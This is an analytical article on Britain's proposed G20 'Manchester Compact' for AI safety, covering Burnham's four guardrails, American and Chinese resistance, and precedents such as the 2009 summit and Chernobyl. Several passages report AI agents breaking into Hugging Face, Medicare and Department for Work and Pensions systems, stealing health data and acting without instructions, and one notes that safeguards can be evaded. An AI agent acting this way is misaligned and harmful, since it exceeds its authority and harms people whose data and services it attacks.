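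Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration damaged its reputation more than safety. A spokesman for the prime minister said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests", according to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*. The government also complained, fairly, that the text said too little about national security and was vague about global governance. But the only other prominent refusal came from the United States, whose vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to attack "excessive regulation" and warn against working with authoritarian governments. Britain did sign a separate agreement on cybersecurity, but it still looked as though it was following Washington. *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026), from the Armenian news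 site mitk.am, says Britain tends to follow the Americans in deciding which agreements to skip.

In 2019 the G20 adopted non-binding AI principles taken from the OECD. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or a rivalry. He takes this as a sign that the group has kept AI separate from its members' disputes. This is weak evidence, because governments can easily compete over AI without saying so in a communiqué.

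### Did the companies keep their promises?

The 16 companies that made promises in Seoul were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Several missed the deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI met it with a draft. More have published since. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) reports that the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that nobody knows how well they work in practice. Skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

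The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Outsiders can hardly check this because each company measures the risk itself. It is easier to check whether companies give government testers early access, and their record on this is mixed, as AISI found in 2024 and again with Mythos 5.1. Companies have generally been more willing to publish documents than to let outsiders test the claims in them.

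### The plan for Manchester

On 30 November 2026 Burnham set out four guardrails that he wants countries to agree on, which 10 Downing Street published the next day:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
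4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Within a few years, the second and third could become rules that an outsider could check. The first is mostly a research problem. A government can require a developer to install an off switch, but AISI doubts that current safety methods will be good enough for much more capable systems. The fourth combines a hope everyone shares with a security problem that would need its own rules.

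Burnham and his staff were still working on the four principles the weekend before he presented them, according to enikos.gr's summary of a Politico analysis. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed much more work. A Labour MP complained that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20. Britain has a year to improve its hasty draft, but it can't begin serious negotiations until it knows which promises it wants most.

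AISI is to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want their models evaluated. Some in the British government see this as the first of two stages. Companies would begin with technical standards, many already in draft, that they could largely police themselves. A formal global agreement would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, did not expect the institute to produce fully formed standards in time, because they take years to develop.

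In early December there was no public sign of AISI's standards, and the Miami summit had not yet taken place. British officials did not expect much from the summit, because the Americans had planned no separate session on AI and the war in Ukraine was likely to dominate after Donald Trump invited Russia. They hoped Burnham would get a chance to speak about AI, and planned to raise the four guardrails in private. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for Britain at the G20, told Politico that the negotiators' first meeting, in December or January, and their March meeting usually decide what a summit will try to agree. The March 2027 meeting may therefore matter more than the Miami summit, because a specific promise that isn't in the draft by then will be hard to add later.

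### Who could block it?

The G20 has no founding treaty, no votes and no permanent staff. The host drafts a text and the members negotiate until nobody objects, so any member can weaken it.

American objections will be the most serious. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (WSOC-TV, 2026). The leaders were due to formally adopt his government's Carolina Principles in Miami. The principles discourage new regulatory bodies and encourage governments to consider what would be lost by delaying a useful product, according to Business Standard.

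Britain could still argue that an incident-reporting standard run by existing agencies fits the Carolina Principles, though it could not argue this for a new body that licenses models. Standards are one of six subjects in the G20 ministers' statement, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said countries should concentrate on writing rules for "novel" situations, according to The Indian Express's *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*. An AI agent breaking into another company without instructions is surely such a situation.

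The other G20 members could also go ahead without the United States. It stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the rest still adopted a declaration with passages on AI. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* described this as a sign that others would take the lead if Washington stepped back. But agreement was easier in Johannesburg because the passages were mainly about development and fair access. A safety agreement without the United States would leave out most of the developers whose behaviour it was meant to change.

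China has signed general texts, including those from Bletchley, Paris and Delhi. But Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that it can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. They add that the United States has no incentive to limit its companies by international agreement when it can regulate them at home.

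China also suspects that Western governments use safety as an excuse to keep technology from it. A social media account linked to its state broadcaster made this accusation in September. On 15 November Britain joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from "hostile actors". The declaration did not name China, but a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings" the next day, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese government. Britain may have good reasons to protect its supply chains, but signing such declarations will make it harder for Burnham to act as an honest broker.

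In November 2024 the two powers agreed on something like the first guardrail, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to open a laboratory to inspectors or give up anything it was known to want. That suggests Britain could get both to endorse a one-sentence statement supporting human control of AI. Getting them to agree on what a developer must do to keep control would be much harder. According to Hornung (2026), in *Burnham*, Burnham told The Economist that an agreement between them on supervising AI "feels challenging".

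Russia is also a G20 member. Burnham said that British sanctions would keep Vladimir Putin out of Manchester. Another Russian official could accept the text, but European diplomats refused even to appear in a group photograph with the Russian foreign minister at a G20 event in Atlanta. Russia has little reason to oppose AI safety itself, but it could hold up the AI text to win a concession on sanctions or Ukraine.

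The plan is slow, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act, The Straits Times reported. He could reduce the delay by asking ministers to agree on the easier parts in the spring, starting with whom each government should call after a serious incident. South Korea's G20 presidency in 2028 should help with any unfinished work, because the country co-hosted the Seoul summit and has its own institute.

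### Other negotiations

Washington and Beijing are already talking without Britain. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi in September, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. These two governments could do more to prevent an AI accident from turning into a conflict than the rest of the G20 together, because nearly all frontier developers answer to one of them. But other countries get no warnings through a private channel. If a Chinese company's agent got into the computer systems of banks in New York and London, Beijing might tell only the Americans. Britain could use the G20 to ask that warnings reach every country affected.

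The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes all 193 member states, so countries that only buy AI get a say. It opened in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York in May 2027. It cannot make rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues worry that the UN's search for consensus produces texts so weak that everyone can accept them. Burnham could still use the May meeting, six months before Manchester, to find out which proposals have wide support.

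*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, the September statement by heads of state and government, went further than either by calling for an institution that could verify agreements. Chatham House counts 20 countries and the EU as signatories and points out that they are not all democracies. The statement does not commit anyone to pay for the institution or obey it.

Britain did not sign in Paris. A person familiar with the government's thinking told mitk.am that the government feared signing formal agreements at this stage could alienate the White House. This comes from one anonymous source speaking about agreements in general, but it fits Britain's decision in Paris. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who has represented the country in UN work on AI, warned that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside if they could.

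France soon tried to take the initiative. On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together online to support independent evaluations and better incident reporting. Seven companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, and a public directory would list non-sensitive evaluation results. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

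Burnham took part in that meeting, and the French text covers much of what is in his first three guardrails. A Manchester Compact that repeated them in general terms would add little. The compact could improve on the French text by including deadlines or an agreed definition of an incident, or by gaining the support of the American and Chinese governments.

Smaller agreements can be more practical. In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that does not need the G20's approval. They will develop compatible security standards and exchange sensitive information through their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

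### What Gordon Brown did in 2009

Burnham often compares his plan with Britain's last turn as G20 host. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, Gordon Brown brought the leaders to London, where they pledged an additional $1.1 trillion for the world economy (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). About half was for the International Monetary Fund, and governments had already announced some of the money. In his September speech at the UN, Burnham praised the small working groups that drew up principles for each country to apply at home (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU*, 2026).

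The London summit also created the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for dangers to the financial system. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had founded ten years earlier. The board can't make laws or fine banks, but it publishes an annual list of those whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make them hold more capital to absorb losses. An AI board could similarly identify the developers whose models pose the greatest risks, and each country's regulator could then require extra tests. The International Network might be a starting point, since eight of its ten members belong to the G20, though China and India would have to join.

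But the Financial Stability Board works because national regulators have legal powers over banks. Few countries have a regulator with similar powers over AI developers, and Britain does not.

Brown also had better conditions than Burnham does. Banks were failing in all the large economies at once, so every leader wanted a solution. George W. Bush had already called the first G20 leaders' summit, in Washington in November 2008, and American officials were deeply involved in the rescue. Brown was offering money that other governments needed. Burnham can offer AISI's expertise, which Norway may value highly but the White House probably does not. Although AI could harm every country, the United States and China still expect to gain from being ahead in it.

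Even with these advantages, agreement took a long time to affect banks. Leaders created the board less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, but regulators did not publish Basel III, the new international rules on bank capital, until December 2010. If AI rules followed Manchester at the same speed, they would be ready in July 2029, and countries would still have to turn them into law. Britain has delayed the last part of Basel III until 2027, partly because it wanted to see what the Americans would do. London's banks compete with New York's, and British ministers would also be tempted to wait for the Americans on AI.

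Wilkinson and colleagues also criticise the 2009 reforms because poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little influence over the new rules. The same could happen with an AI agreement drafted by rich countries, although the African Union has since joined the G20.

### Does agreement need a disaster?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on international AI rules may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They do not want a crisis, but they advise preparing draft treaties, emergency powers and ways to contact other governments now, because the opportunity may be short and unprepared countries may have to accept rules that others write.

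The nuclear accident at Chernobyl is their most encouraging example. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Exactly five months later, governments adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on helping them deal with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, so the negotiators already had a basis to work from.

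The WannaCry attack of May 2017 changed little internationally, because no organisation had the job of responding. The malicious program locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. It cost the National Health Service £92 million. A lone researcher stopped it by registering a web address that the program checked. Britain then strengthened its own system for dealing with cyber-attacks. COVID-19 was far worse, killing millions of people, but governments still mostly chose their own policies.

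A crisis can speed up an agreement that is already nearly ready, but it doesn't reliably create one. Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, said in July that the world could not wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). Even after Hiroshima, it took 12 years to found the International Atomic Energy Agency and 23 to agree the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

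Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had begun to use them widely. That was easier than limiting AI, because few generals thought such weapons would win a war. The ban suggests that what governments expect to give up in an agreement matters at least as much as whether a disaster comes first.

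The incidents of 2026 have been a partial test of the crisis argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September Australia's prime minister told the UN that they had also broken into the website of Medicare, the country's health insurance scheme, and stolen health data, mitk.am reported. The November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions convinced Burnham that the danger was urgent, according to a source quoted by Politico. Leaders have responded to the incidents by making speeches, signing calls and ordering reviews, but the American and Chinese governments have not yet accepted common limits.

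A larger disaster might lead to an agreement, but it could also make one less likely. If an American company's AI agent shut down hospitals in Shanghai, China might treat the incident as an attack, and Washington might refuse to release the evidence. The financial crisis gave every government a similar problem, whereas an AI accident could clearly be the fault of someone in one country and mostly harm people in another. Loss of control could also be impossible to reverse, and it would then be too late to negotiate.

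Krasodomski, who helped write the March paper, was more hopeful by December about what Britain could do through the G20, provided the United States and China take part. The two positions are compatible, because a draft on incident reporting that fails in Manchester would still be ready if governments suddenly wanted it. But some of Britain's aims do not require both governments. Macron persuaded seven companies to sign his text directly, and a standard that the American developers follow would reduce the risk even if China ignored it. Britain needs both governments mainly for limits that would put either country at a disadvantage if it alone obeyed them.

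### Declaration, standard, coalition or treaty

"Compact" has no fixed legal meaning, so the Manchester Compact could take several forms. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, for example, isn't binding. Suppose governments want AI developers to report every serious incident within 72 hours.

| Form | Who must agree | What changes | What happens to a company that doesn't report |
|---|---|---|---|
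| Declaration | The leaders at the summit | Nothing until governments or companies act on it | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out |
| Voluntary standard | Each company that adopts it | Those companies record and report incidents in the same way | It may lose customers who require the standard |
| Coalition agreement | A few governments, and usually their parliaments | Companies must report if they do business in those countries | The member countries can fine it |
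| Treaty | Every member state, usually through its parliament | Each member must make the duty law | Its own government is responsible for punishing it |

Leaders might say in a declaration that fast reporting is important. This would give campaigners something to quote, and perhaps make it harder for a government to oppose reporting rules later. But it would not settle whether an agent that scans a stranger's computer without breaking in has caused an incident.

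A voluntary standard would have to answer that question and specify what a report must contain and who receives it. Companies could adopt it within months, and a government could later copy it into law or require it in public contracts. AISI's expertise is most useful here. But a company can abandon the standard as soon as an incident is embarrassing enough.

A coalition could make the duty binding where its members have enough influence. Britain, Canada and Norway could pass matching laws and exchange the reports they receive. An American developer would probably comply, because reporting is a much smaller burden than losing three markets. The three governments would not learn about a model that a company used only inside the United States unless the law covered the company's conduct abroad, and the company might challenge such a law.

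A treaty could cover those internal models if the United States joined, since each member would have to regulate the developers on its own territory. But the American Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, or 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. A president can avoid that vote by making a political agreement instead, but the next president can abandon it more easily than a treaty.

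A binding treaty can still require little of its members. In September 2024 Britain, the United States and the EU signed a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights and democracy. It allows governments to exempt their national security activities, so it would do little about the military uses of AI that the American and Chinese governments care about most. A precise reporting standard that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all followed could reveal more about dangerous incidents than a treaty with a hundred members and vague duties.
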